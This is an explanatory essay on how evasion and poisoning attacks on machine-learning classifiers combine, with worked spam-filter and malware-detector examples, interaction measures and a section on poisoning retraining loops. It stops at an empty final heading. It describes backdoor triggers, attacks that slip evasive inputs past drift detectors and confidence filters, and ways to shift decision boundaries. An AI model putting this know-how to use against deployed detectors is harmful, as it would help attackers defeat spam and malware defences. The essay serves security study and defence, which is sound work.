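# How Evasion and Poisoning Attacks on a Classifier Interact

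## Evasion, poisoning and a classifier's decision boundary

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, such as email into spam and legitimate mail, or photographs of road signs into stop signs and speed limits. In an evasion attack, someone changes an input so that a trained classifier gives the wrong answer. In a poisoning attack, someone corrupts the training data, or the model during training, so that the resulting classifier makes errors. Researchers have mostly studied the two attacks separately, but an attacker can use both, which raises the question of whether they do more damage together than either does alone.

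Evasion and poisoning together can do more damage than either attack alone, and sometimes more than the sum of the two, but only if the poison weakens the classifier on the same inputs that the attacker later alters. When the poison consists of earlier evasive inputs, the defender generally must also have mislabeled a good share of them.

In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) took malicious Windows programs that automatic tools had disguised, labelled them as harmless and added them to a malware classifier's training data. When these files made up 0.5% of the data, the evasion rate (the share of disguised malware that the classifier accepts as harmless) rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. On ordinary files, the classifier's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how much malware it catches with how many of its alarms are correct, stayed near 0.996,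 so routine testing would not have revealed the poisoning. When the added files were labelled correctly, the classifier generally got better at catching disguised malware. The increase in evasion may be smaller on other datasets, since the files came from only 17 malware families and many resembled one another. Košťál and Jureček did not test whether evasion and poisoning together do more damage than the sum of what each does alone.

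### Score, boundary and margin

Picture a spam filter that looks at just two numbers for each message: the sales words per hundred words ($x_1$) and the ordinary work words per hundred ($x_2$). Every message is then a point on a sheet of graph paper, with sales words running to the right and work words running upward. Suppose training has produced this score:

$$s(x) = 3x_1 - 4x_2 - 5$$

The filter blocks a message when the score is above zero and delivers it otherwise. The points that score zero form a straight line across the sheet, called the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes from one class to the other. With thousands of features, the boundary is a surface in a space of thousands of dimensions, and a neural network can bend it into complicated shapes, but it still marks where the answer changes.

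A sales pitch with five sales words per hundred and no work words sits at (5, 0) and scores 10. Its margin is its distance from the boundary, which for a straight boundary is the score divided by the length of the weight vector. The weight vector (3, −4) has length 5, so the margin is 10/5 = 2. A spammer who cuts some sales words and adds some work words can reach the boundary by moving the message 2 units, to (3.8, 1.6). A spammer who only adds work words must move it 2.5 units, to (5, 2.5).

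The learning algorithm sets the weights 3 and 4 during training by searching for a rule that makes few errors on the labelled examples, usually with a penalty for complicated rules. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues point out in *The security of machine learning* (2010) that many learning methods assume the inputs in use will come from the same distribution as the training examples. An attacker can break that assumption by changing the inputs in use (evasion) or the training examples (poisoning).

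### Evasion as a search over inputs

In evasion the classifier stays fixed while the attacker searches for a better input. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field's first decade, write the search like this:

$$\max_{x'} \; \Big[ \max_{l \neq k} f_l(x') - f_k(x') \Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \le d_{\max}, \quad x_{\text{lb}} \le x' \le x_{\text{ub}}$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $k$ is its true class, and $f_l(x')$ is the classifier's score for class $l$ on the altered input $x'$. The attacker looks for the altered input on which the highest-scoring wrong class outscores the true class by the largest margin. The distance between the original and the altered input may not exceed $d_{\max}$, the attacker's budget, and every feature must stay between a lower and an upper bound. For images, the bounds keep pixel values between 0 and 255. Malware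 is harder to alter because the program must still work after the change, so an attacker can often add features but not remove them.

With only two classes, the attacker pushes $s(x')$ as far below zero as the budget allows. A budget of 1 is too small to get the sales pitch at (5, 0) past the filter, but a budget of 3 is more than enough. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as a stop sign read as a speed limit, maximises the score of that class instead. This is one form of targeted attack, which aims at chosen inputs or a chosen class rather than at errors in general.

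An attacker who can change an input by more than the minimum needed to evade a classifier has no reason to stop at the decision boundary. People often equate evasion with the margin, the smallest change that alters the classifier's output, which Biggio and Roli consider a misconception about security. A proper test limits the size of the change, lets the attacker use the full amount, and records how accuracy falls as the limit rises. Larger changes also matter for combined attacks, because an input deep on the wrong side of the boundary will stay there even if later training shifts the boundary a little.

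If a classifier's score is smooth, an attacker can follow the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest. Real attackers often use simpler methods. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 evasive ones, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images without any optimisation.

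### Poisoning as a problem with two levels

A poisoner cannot simply search over inputs, because the classifier under attack does not exist yet. The attacker chooses data, the victim trains on it, and only then does the damage appear. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, express this as one optimisation problem inside another. In slightly shortened notation:

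$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L(V, \theta^{\star}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^{\star} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(D \cup D_p^{\delta}, \theta)$$

In the right-hand part, the victim trains on the clean data $D$ and the attacker's samples $D_p^{\delta}$ to find the parameters $\theta^{\star}$ (in the spam filter, the weights and the constant) that minimize the training loss, a measure of error. In the left-hand part, the attacker picks from the set $\Delta$ of changes it can make the change $\delta$ that makes those parameters perform as badly as possible on clean validation data $V$.

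The attacker therefore moves the boundary indirectly, by predicting how the poison will affect training. Testing a candidate poison in principle requires training the classifier again, and for deep networks the direct methods are too slow and numerically unstable. Attackers rely on shortcuts instead, and in 2022 Cinà and colleagues still thought it unclear whether poison meant to cause errors in general could seriously harm deep networks under practical conditions.

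Suppose poisoned training data changes the constant in the spam filter's score, so that the new score is $3x_1 - 4x_2 - 11$. The sales pitch at (5, 0) now scores 4, so the filter still blocks it. But its margin has fallen from 2 to 0.8, so a spammer with an evasion budget of 1 can now get it through, even though that budget was too small against the original filter.

Whether poisoning makes evasion easier or harder depends on the direction of the shift. Suppose a rival merchant poisons the same filter to make it block more legitimate mail, and the constant becomes −1. The pitch's margin then grows to 2.8, and evasion is harder than it was before any attack.

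An evasion attack can also poison the training data without a separate poisoning attack. When a defender labels inputs seen in use and adds them to the next training set, any evasive input that gets the wrong label becomes a poisoning sample.

### Indiscriminate, targeted, subpopulation and backdoor poisoning

The formula above describes indiscriminate poisoning, in which the attacker tries to raise the classifier's error on clean inputs in general. In an example from Cinà and colleagues, a straight line separates stop signs from speed-limit signs, and a few well-placed poisoning samples rotate the whole line so that many ordinary signs end up on the wrong side. Defenders can usually notice such attacks because, as NIST observes, they cause a large drop in the standard performance measures that developers already monitor.

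Targeted poisoning tries to change how the classifier labels a few known inputs without affecting its other predictions. In the formula, the attacker minimises the sum of two losses, one on clean validation data with its true labels and one on the chosen inputs with the labels the attacker wants. In the road-sign picture, the boundary stays almost where it was, except that it now separates one stop sign from the others.

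Subpopulation poisoning, which Jagielski, Severi and colleagues introduced in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), falls between these two. It targets a whole domain, meaning a recognisable region of inputs such as one malware family or messages on one subject. According to *Fragile Giants* (2024), it differs from targeted poisoning because the attacker aims at a distribution of inputs and does not need to know the individual inputs in advance. The attacker picks out the domain by matching features or clustering the data, then flips labels or optimises samples within it. The classifier then makes errors on natural, unaltered inputs from that domain. Jagielski and colleagues prove that under some assumptions no defence against this is possible. Susceptibility varies considerably between domains, as experiments in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning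 Attacks* (2023) showed for the subpopulations of Adult, a standard benchmark dataset.

Backdoor poisoning makes a model misclassify any input that carries a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In the best-known version, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to a class of the attacker's choice. The model learns to associate the patch with that class, so it might classify a stop sign with the patch as a speed limit sign. It still classifies clean images correctly.

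A backdoor attacker interferes with both training and inputs in use, as in a combination of poisoning and evasion, but a backdoor's trigger is a fixed pattern planted during training. An evasion attacker instead finds a change for a particular input against a model that already exists. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, though an attacker can still choose to add evasion to any other kind of poisoning.

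### What the attacker knows and can touch

Security researchers classify attackers by knowledge as well as by aim. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model and its parameters. Such full knowledge is rarely realistic, but assuming it shows the worst case. A black-box attacker can at most send queries and read the answers. This is often enough, as NIST reports that recent evasion methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, perhaps the type of model but not its parameters. Grey-box attackers commonly train a surrogate for the victim's model, prepare the attack on the surrogate, and rely on it to work against the victim's model too.

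Even a black-box attacker has to know at least roughly what kind of features a classifier uses. Biggio and Roli give the example of a malware detector that monitors what a program does when it runs. Adding code that never executes will have no effect on such a detector.

| Attack | Touches in training | Touches at the time of use | Needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Nothing | The input | The kind of features in use, plus the model, a surrogate or answers to queries |
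| Indiscriminate poisoning | Some samples, their labels or both | Nothing | Little for random label flips; the data and model, or surrogates, for optimised poison |
| Targeted poisoning | Some samples, often without control of labels | Nothing | The inputs to be misjudged, and usually the model or a surrogate |
| Subpopulation poisoning | Some samples or labels in one domain | Nothing | What marks out the domain; little about the model |
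| Backdoor poisoning | Some samples, or the model itself | The input, by adding the trigger | The trigger, which the attacker chooses |

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies samples but does not control their labels. NIST gives malware classification as a realistic case, because anyone can submit files to a threat intelligence platform, and antivirus signatures or other outside methods then supply the labels. An attacker can still get a file mislabelled by making it evasive enough to fool the labelling tools.

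### From the first taxonomy to the 2022 survey

Biggio and Roli trace the field back to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past linear filters. The first poisoning attacks, in 2006, targeted systems that generate signatures for computer worms. That year, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues proposed a common taxonomy in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, which they extended in 2010.

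The taxonomy has three axes. The first is influence. A causative attack alters the training data, while an exploratory attack only exploits the trained classifier. The second is the security violation. An attack violates integrity if it gets hostile inputs accepted, and availability if it gets legitimate ones blocked. The third is specificity, which ranges from one particular input to a broad class. Treating each axis as binary gives eight kinds of attack. One of the spam examples in Barreno and colleagues is a causative attack on integrity. Before a campaign with the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", the spammer sends harmless messages that use the same words in another order. A filter that uses only which words occur cannot distinguish these messages from the pitch, so it learns to accept both.

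The 2010 version also treats each attack as a game. In the exploratory game, the attacker chooses only how to produce the inputs the classifier receives in use. In the causative game, the attacker also chooses how to influence the training data, and may look at the trained classifier before producing those inputs, so this game already includes the combined attack. Barreno and colleagues describe an example, the "red herring" attack on a virus detector. The attacker plants an irrelevant feature in every malicious sample that the defender trains on, and the detector learns to treat that feature as a necessary sign of an attack. Later the attacker sends malicious code without it.

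Twelve years later, Cinà and colleagues wrote in a survey that "only a few works study evasion and poisoning together", and concluded that little was known about how poisoning interacts with other attacks. The studies they listed had mixed results. Mehra and colleagues had used poisoning to weaken certified defences against evasion, which guarantee a correct answer within some radius around an input. Weng and colleagues had found nearly the opposite for backdoors: where the backdoor worked well, evasion tended to succeed less often, and vice versa. Some later work varies both attacks at once. *Defense against Joint Poison and Evasion Attacks* (2024), a case study of software for managing distributed energy resources, tests every combination of three strengths of poisoning and three of evasion.

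## What it means for two attacks to do more damage together

Researchers who say that evasion and poisoning do more damage together may mean that the combination does more than the stronger attack alone, that it does more than the two effects added up, or that it succeeds where neither attack could alone. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019), a paper on attacks that change the input and the model together, gives evidence for all three. On a set of skin-lesion images, evasion alone made the classifier give wrong answers with an average confidence of about 0.25, and poisoning alone raised that confidence to about 0.4. The joint attack raised it above 0.8, which is more than the sum of 0.65. With suitable settings, the joint attack could reach a confidence of 1, while either attack alone stayed below 0.9 even under the loosest limits. But the joint attacker could change both the input and the model,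 each by as much as a single attacker could, so part of the gain may come from being allowed more total change.

Some of the three claims can be true while others are false. Suppose a classifier's error rate is 5% when nobody attacks it, 35% under evasion, 25% under poisoning and 55% under both. Evasion adds 30 points, poisoning adds 20, and the two together add 50. If the attacker needs an error rate above 50%, the combination succeeds where neither attack does alone, but it does no more damage than the sum of the two. If the combined error rate were 45% instead, the two attacks together would add 40 points, which is more than evasion adds alone but less than the sum.

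Drug researchers have the same problem and have named the comparisons. In *Analysis of drug combinations*, Foucquier and Guedj (2015) call a comparison with the better drug "highest single agent" and a comparison with the sum "response additivity". "Combination subthresholding" means showing that doses with no effect separately have one together. They warn that this last method can easily mislead. If two drugs narrowly miss statistical significance (p = 0.051) and the combination narrowly reaches it (p = 0.049), the combination may be hardly better than either drug. The same problem arises when an attack is counted as failing at 49% errors and succeeding at 51%.

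### Interaction from four measurements

To find out whether a combination beats the sum, a researcher needs four measurements of damage $D$: with no attack, with evasion only, with poisoning only, and with both. The effect of an attack is the damage it adds to the errors the classifier would have made anyway, so the interaction is

$$I = [D(\text{both}) - D(\text{none})] - [D(\text{evasion}) - D(\text{none})] - [D(\text{poisoning}) - D(\text{none})]$$

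which simplifies to

$$I = D(\text{both}) - D(\text{evasion}) - D(\text{poisoning}) + D(\text{none})$$

A positive $I$ means the two attacks together do more damage than the sum of what each does alone, and a negative $I$ means they do less. Epidemiologists use the same formula for two causes of a disease, and *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) explains it at length.

Here is an invented example with error rates:

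| | Clean training data | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered inputs | 5% | 15% |
| Altered inputs | 25% | 60% |

The interaction is 60 − 25 − 15 + 5 = 25 percentage points. Comparing the rows gives the same number, since poisoning adds 10 points of error on unaltered inputs and 35 on altered ones, a difference of 25.

All four numbers must measure the same kind of damage on the same inputs. If someone measures evasion by the share of malware that gets through and poisoning by the loss of accuracy on ordinary files, the two effects cannot be added. In Košťál and Jureček's malware experiment, a clean classifier accepted 26.1% of disguised malware and a poisoned one accepted 92.8%, which gives two of the four numbers. The other two would be the shares of the same malware that each classifier accepts without the disguise. The classifier's results on ordinary files suggest that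 these shares are low, which would put the interaction above 60 points, but those results come from different files.

Experimenters must also choose whether to prepare the altered inputs against the clean classifier or the poisoned one. Testing the poisoned classifier with inputs prepared against the clean one shows how poisoning affects an evader who does not know about it. Preparing the inputs against the poisoned classifier is a fairer test of a planned combination, because it shows what an informed attacker can do.

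Noise is also a bigger problem for the interaction than for any single measurement. If each of the four error rates has an independent standard error of 1 point, $I$ has a standard error of 2 points. An interaction of 3 points would then be weak evidence that the attacks interact. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023), a study of attacks on graph classifiers, is useful here because it reports all four measurements with their errors in one table.

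### The expected effect depends on the scale

Adding the effects in the invented example gives an expected error rate of 5 + 20 + 10 = 35%. But there are other reasonable ways to predict the combined error rate when neither attack strengthens the other.

One is to treat them as independent. *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* describes the idea, which goes back to the statistician Chester Bliss, with an organism exposed to two compounds that damage different vital systems. The share of organisms that survive both is the share that survives the first multiplied by the share that survives the second. In the example, evasion leaves 75/95 of the classifier's correct answers intact, and poisoning leaves 85/95. Together they should leave

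$$0.95 \times \frac{0.75}{0.95} \times \frac{0.85}{0.95} \approx 0.67$$

so the expected error rate is about 33%. This is slightly below the sum because some inputs would have failed under either attack, and an input can only fail once.

Another way is to add effects on the log-odds scale. The odds of an error are the error rate divided by the rate of correct answers, and adding their logarithms is the same as multiplying the odds ratios. The odds are 1/19 with no attack, 1/3 under evasion and 3/17 under poisoning, so the expected odds under both are

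$$\frac{1}{19} \times \frac{1/3}{1/19} \times \frac{3/17}{1/19} = \frac{19}{17}$$

which is an error rate of about 53%. A simple model makes this prediction exactly right. Suppose each attack lowers the score of every malicious input by a fixed amount, and the scores are spread around their mean in a bell-shaped curve of the type called logistic. The two reductions then add up and the log-odds add up with them. So 18 of the 25 points of interaction in the example would appear even if the attacks did nothing but push scores in the same direction.

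Finally, one could multiply the error rates themselves. Evasion makes errors five times as common and poisoning makes them three times as common, so both together should make them fifteen times as common, for an error rate of 75%.

| Benchmark | Expected error rate | Observed rate of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Better single attack | 25% | 35 points higher |
| Independent effects | 33% | 27 points higher |
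| Added effects | 35% | 25 points higher |
| Added log-odds | 53% | 7 points higher |
| Multiplied error rates | 75% | 15 points lower |

The same four measurements can therefore show a large positive interaction, a small one or a negative one, depending on the scale. This also happens with real data. VanderWeele and Knol give the risk of lung cancer as 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% for non-smokers exposed to asbestos, 0.95% for smokers without asbestos exposure, and 4.5% for people with both. The combined risk is almost 3 percentage points above what adding the separate increases in risk predicts, but only 0.78 times what multiplying the risk ratios predicts. They point out that whenever both causes have some effect, there must be interaction on at least one scale. Stating that evasion and poisoning "interact" is therefore nearly uninformative without specifying the scale.

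Some of this comes from the classifier's threshold, as the spam filter shows. The sales pitch scores 10. An evasion budget of 1 lowers that by at most 5, and the poisoning that moves the constant to −11 lowers it by 6. Neither is enough to get the message through, but together they lower the score by 11, which is. The attacks don't interact at all in their effect on the score, since 11 is just 5 plus 6. Their interaction is as large as it can be when measured by outcomes, because the message is delivered only when both attacks are used.

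For most practical purposes, I think the difference in error rates is the best scale, because the harm to people depends on the number of errors. VanderWeele and Knol make a similar argument in public health, where removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives, even though the risk ratio is higher for non-smokers. In the invented example, cleaning the training data prevents 35 errors per hundred altered inputs and 10 per hundred unaltered ones. The ratios, 2.4 for altered inputs and 3 for unaltered ones, would wrongly suggest that poisoning matters more for the unaltered inputs.

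But the difference can be positive even when neither attack helps the other to work. VanderWeele and Knol describe a disease that needs two independent stages, each with a 1% chance. One cause doubles the chance of the first stage, and another raises the chance of the second to 5%. The risk is 0.01% with neither cause, 0.02% with only the first, 0.05% with only the second, and 0.10% with both. Adding each cause's separate increase to the 0.01% baseline gives only 0.06%, even though neither cause affects the other's stage. The same pattern would appear with malware that must pass two separate checks if poisoning weakened one check and evasion defeated the other.

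If neither attack ever corrects an error, $I$ is a lower bound on the share of inputs that fail under both attacks together but under neither alone, so in the invented example this share is at least 25%. But poisoning can correct errors, for example when a rival merchant's poison makes a spam filter stricter. Without the assumption, VanderWeele and Knol's bound is 60 − 25 − 15 = 20%. Researchers who attack classifiers can also count these inputs directly, because they can run the same input, altered and unaltered, through both a clean and a poisoned classifier, whereas medical researchers can't observe the same patient with and without a history of smoking.

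### Ceilings

Error rates cannot exceed 100%, so an attack that already does nearly all possible damage leaves little for a second one to add. Suppose the error rate is 5% with no attack, 90% under evasion and 20% under poisoning. Adding both increases to the 5% baseline gives 105%, which is impossible. Even if the combined attack makes the classifier wrong every time, the interaction is 100 − 90 − 20 + 5 = −5 points. A researcher who tests only large evasion budgets could conclude that poisoning and evasion interfere with each other, when the 100% limit left no room for a positive interaction.

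Very small budgets hide an interaction too, because nothing happens in any of the four cases. Testing several strengths of each attack can reveal it. Foucquier and Guedj report that fewer than three doses of each drug are unlikely to demonstrate synergy. Measuring something that has not hit its limit, such as the margin, also helps. With an evasion budget of 3, the sales pitch gets past both the clean and the poisoned spam filter, so the poison doesn't change the error rate, but it still lowers the margin from 2 to 0.8.

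### One budget or two

Foucquier and Guedj describe a paradox in which a drug appears to work in synergy with itself, and it applies to attacks too. Suppose 4 units of a drug produce 25% of the maximum effect and 8 units produce 91%. If 8 units are split equally between two tubes and treated as two different drugs, adding their effects gives a prediction of 50% and assuming independence gives about 44%. The actual effect is 91%, so the two "drugs" appear synergistic. An evader could create the same appearance against the spam filter by calling two changes of 1.1 units each "attack A" and "attack B", since each is too small to cross a margin of 2 but together they cross it.

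Giving the combined attacker two full budgets can therefore produce an interaction that has nothing to do with the attacks being different. To rule this out, the combination has to compete with a single attack that spends the whole budget. The difficulty is that evasion and poisoning come in different units, such as changes to pixels and numbers of training samples. Pharmacologists get round this by asking how much of each drug would produce the same effect alone. Applied to attacks, their combination index is

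$$\text{CI} = \frac{a}{A} + \frac{b}{B}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the amounts of evasion and poisoning in the combination, and $A$ and $B$ are the amounts that would do the same damage alone. An index below 1 means that the combination is cheaper than expected. The sales pitch needs 2 units of evasion alone, or poisoning that shifts the constant by 10. After a shift of 6 it needs 0.8 units, and the index is 0.8/2 + 6/10 = 1. By this measure the two attacks simply substitute for each other.

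The index doesn't work if one attack could never do the damage alone, as with a backdoor's poison and its trigger. Any damage beyond the ordinary error rate then comes from the combination, but the poison and trigger are two halves of one attack.

Poisoning also takes work only once, while evasion takes work for every input. Suppose poisoning takes 100 hours and cuts the time needed to disguise each message from 2 hours to 0.8. The attacker would save 60 hours over 50 messages, which is less than the poisoning took, but 120 hours over 100 messages. So the better use of a budget shared between the two attacks can depend on how many inputs the attacker wants to get past the classifier.

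*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) compares two ways to combine two kinds of evasion. One attacker picks the more effective kind of change for each input, while another mixes them, spending a fraction β of one budget and 1 − β of the other. For linear classifiers and changes to pixel values under two standard measures of size, the paper proves that mixing gains nothing over choosing. When one of the changes is a rotation or shift of the image, mixing can cause more errors than choosing, even though the fractions still add up to one.

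Different practical questions call for different comparisons:

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Should an attacker with limited means use both methods? | The combination against the better single attack, with the same total budget |
| Do separate tests of evasion and poisoning understate the danger? | The combination against the added effects, with a full budget for each attack |
| Which defence would prevent more errors? | Errors under both attacks against errors after removing one of them |
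| If a classifier withstands each attack up to some limit, does it withstand both? | Both attacks at those limits against each one alone |
| Do the attacks help each other, or only push in the same direction? | The combination against the log-odds prediction, or the combination index |

### One attacker, two attackers, or nobody's plan

When one attacker uses both methods, they usually draw on the same time and money, so a fair comparison gives them a shared budget. The attacker also knows exactly what the poison was for and can design the evasive inputs around it. Two cooperating attackers may each have a full budget and different access, such as a data supplier who can poison and a customer who can only send inputs, but they have to share what they know. In *SoK*, a survey of such cases, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "collusion" for explicit coordination in which one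 attack's results improve another.

Attacks can also combine by accident. When a defender retrains on one spammer's mislabelled message, another spammer may benefit without knowing why. This harms the defender whether or not the spammers planned it, but an experiment that optimises both attacks together will overstate the damage that uncoordinated attacks do.

Some evidence suggests that unplanned effects can be large, although it concerns several poisoning attacks and no evasion. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) put multiple backdoor-style attacks into one training set. On a dataset of German traffic signs, an attack that used a single pixel failed completely by itself but succeeded more than 90% of the time when the other attacks were present. Some attacks did worse when combined with others.

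### The 2025 study of attack compositions

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, systematically studied how one attack can strengthen another. They covered four attacks on a finished model, which were evasion and three that extract private information. Membership inference reveals whether a particular example was in the training data. Attribute inference reveals something about an example that the model was not meant to disclose, and property inference reveals something about the training data as a whole, such as the proportion of men and women.

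Liu and colleagues sorted combinations by when the supporting attack helps: while the attacker prepares the main attack, while it runs, or afterwards, when the attacker corrects its results. They tested four combinations on three image datasets and three neural network designs. These are the accuracies for one network, ResNet18, trained on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs:

| Main attack | Supporting attack | Main attack alone | Combination |
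|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Property inference, in preparation | 0.500 | 0.894 |
| Membership inference | Evasion, while it runs | 0.664 | 0.851 |
| Property inference | Evasion, while it runs | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Membership inference | Property inference, afterwards | 0.631 | 0.669 |

The jump in the top row is large because it starts from 0.500, the accuracy of guessing. The main attack had failed because its own training data had the wrong proportions, which property inference corrected. On another network, VGG19, the main attack already worked on the same photographs, and the combination raised its accuracy only from 0.905 to 0.921.

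In these experiments, the attacker uses evasion only to measure how far an input must move before the model's answer changes, which gives an estimate of the input's margin. Margins tend to differ between examples the model trained on and examples it did not, so they help the attacker tell the two apart.

Combining attacks did not always help. Liu and colleagues also trained models with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one example. On CIFAR10 with the strongest privacy setting, adding evasion lowered the accuracy of property inference from 0.890 to 0.610. These models had very poor accuracy after privacy training, and Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the models' outputs. On a dataset of celebrity faces, where the models still worked well, adding evasion raised property inference accuracy from 0.740 to 0.790.

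All of these results compare a combination with the main attack alone, so they show that a second attack can help. They do not test whether the combination does more damage than the two attacks' separate effects added together. There is no obvious way to add those effects, since the number of wrong answers that evasion causes and the accuracy of membership inference measure different things.

Liu and colleagues left out poisoning and all other attacks on training because such attacks require access to the victim's training process or data. They call the assumption that one attacker can act both during training and afterwards "overly strong", and they consider attacks on deployed models the most realistic place to start. Their reasoning is reasonable for a company that trains a model once on data it controls. It is less convincing for a spam filter or malware detector that regularly retrains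 on what people send it, because anyone who can submit an input may also be able to influence the training data.

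## How undetected evasion moves the boundary when a classifier is retrained

Defenders retrain spam filters and malware detectors because both harmful and harmless inputs change over time. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) compared detectors with and without retraining on EMBER, a dataset of features from 1.5 million Windows programs. A detector trained only on the first month averaged an F1 of 0.66 over the following months, while one retrained every month on correctly labelled programs averaged 0.91. Part of that gap comes from joining two releases of the dataset that had sampled programs differently, but a detector that is never retrained will usually get worse. Most defenders therefore run a retraining loop, in which they collect inputs seen in use, label them and add them to the next training set.

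An attacker who gets an evasive input past the classifier may also get it into that training set. Five things have to be true for this to make a later attack easier:

1. The evasion succeeds and nobody notices.
2. The defender keeps the input for training.
3. The input enters the training set with the wrong label.
4. The learning algorithm can move the boundary near that input without changing much elsewhere.
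5. The attacker's next target lies in the region where the boundary moved.

Each of these five conditions is plausible, but the attacker needs all of them, and meeting some makes others harder to meet. For example, the inputs that move the boundary most tend to be the ones a careful defender would look at first.

### An example with one score

Suppose a classifier gives every item a score. Harmless items average 0 and malicious items average 4, and the scores in both classes follow a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 1. The two classes are equally common. The learning algorithm puts the boundary midway between the averages, at 2, and items below it pass. The classifier gets 2.3% of each class wrong.

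An attacker can lower an item's score by up to 1. The item that the attacker cares about scores 3.2, so the best the attacker can do is 2.2, and the classifier still blocks it. But other malicious items start at 2.9, and the attacker can bring those down to 1.9, where they pass. Suppose the defender keeps them, labels them harmless, and ends up with a training set in which they make up 25% of the harmless class. The average of that class rises from 0 to 0.25 × 1.9 = 0.475, and the new boundary is

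$$\frac{0.475 + 4}{2} \approx 2.24$$

The altered target at 2.2 now passes. The unaltered target at 3.2 still fails, so the attacker needs both the poison and the evasion. Average error on clean items rises only from 2.3% to 2.6%, which a defender could easily mistake for noise.

The same curves give the four measurements needed to calculate an interaction:

| Malicious items that pass | Boundary at 2 | Boundary at 2.24 |
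|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| Lowered by 1 | 15.9% | 22.3% |

The interaction is 22.3 − 15.9 − 3.9 + 2.3 = 4.8 percentage points, so the two attacks do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. If their effects are added on the log-odds scale instead, the expected pass rate is 24.7%, slightly more than the actual 22.3%. The two attacks push in the same direction, and the extra damage appears because more malicious items score around 3 than around 2.

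Repeating the attack moves the boundary only a limited distance. Suppose the attacker always places new evasive items 0.1 below the current boundary, and these items always make up 25% of the defender's training set. The boundary moves to 2.24 in the first round and 2.27 in the second, then stops. To push it further, the attacker has to supply a larger share. With 50%, the boundary would settle at about 2.63.

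If the defender gives the same items the right label, they make up 25% of the malicious class, whose average falls to 3.475, and the boundary moves to 1.74. Evasion gets harder, with only 10.3% of malicious items able to pass after a reduction of 1, compared with 15.9% before. But false alarms on harmless items rise from 2.3% to about 4%.

An attacker may want those false alarms. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) describes a spam filter whose false alarms increase significantly after it retrains on malicious emails designed to cause them. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues had shown in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless, and could also make it block particular legitimate emails. The attack messages were correctly labelled as spam, so accurate labels did not prevent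 the attack.

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) report a more extreme case with images. Classifiers trained on evasive images with their original labels were useless on natural images. The same images were useful training data when given the labels that the evasion had aimed for. Fowl and colleagues take this to mean that evasive images contain real features of the class they imitate. Adversarial training, a defence that adds correctly labelled evasive inputs to the training data, therefore has a drawback to manage as well.

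In practice a defender will label some evasive items correctly and others wrongly. Suppose there is again one evasive item for every three clean harmless ones, and the defender mislabels a share τ of the evasive items as harmless. The boundary moves in the attacker's favour only if τ is above about 53%, and the altered target at 2.2 passes only if τ is above about 93%. These thresholds depend heavily on the learning algorithm. In one of Košťál and Jureček's malware experiments, a τ of 20% was enough to raise the evasion rate.

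### Getting past the other checks and into the training set

The example assumes that an item succeeds if it passes the classifier. Many defenders also run a drift detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data for a person to inspect. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the classifier accepted the malware and the drift detector did not rank it among the 500 most unusual samples. The defender picked samples to inspect from a month of about 6,200 Windows programs.

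Larger changes to an input usually work better against a classifier alone. Yang and colleagues found that this stopped being true when the defender also used CADE, a drift detector that measures how far an input lies from the centre of each known class. Beyond a certain size, larger changes lowered the attack's overall success rate because the altered malware no longer resembled anything in the training set. Large changes still worked against another detector, Transcendent, which measures distance from a boundary between the classes, because a file far from the centre of the harmless class can also be far from that boundary.

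An undetected evasive input may never reach the training set, because defenders collect far more inputs than they can label. They commonly choose among them in one of two ways. In active learning, the defender sends the most informative inputs to an expert, often those the classifier is least certain about. In self-training, the classifier labels new inputs itself, and the defender keeps only the high-confidence labels. Both rules work against an attacker whose input has barely crossed the boundary. At a score of 1.9, the classifier in the example is only 60% confident that an input is harmless, so active learning would send it to an expert and self-training would discard it.

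The attacker can respond by pushing items deeper into harmless territory. This table shows what that costs in the example:

| Score of the evasive items | Confidence that they are harmless | Malicious items that the attacker can move this far | Share of the harmless class needed to let the target pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 60% | 14% | 21% |
| 1.45 | 90% | 6% | 28% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 2% | 40% |

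A defender who requires 90% confidence would stop the original attack, because items at 1.45 with a share of 25% move the boundary only to 2.18. But the attack would succeed with a share just 3 percentage points higher, so the rule is a modest obstacle for anyone who can send many inputs. It would be a much bigger obstacle with a different learning algorithm, such as a support vector machine. Every item affects an average, but a support vector machine fits its boundary to the items nearest that boundary and largely ignores those well inside the class on their label. Evasive items deep inside that class might therefore have no effect at all.

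### Where the labels come from

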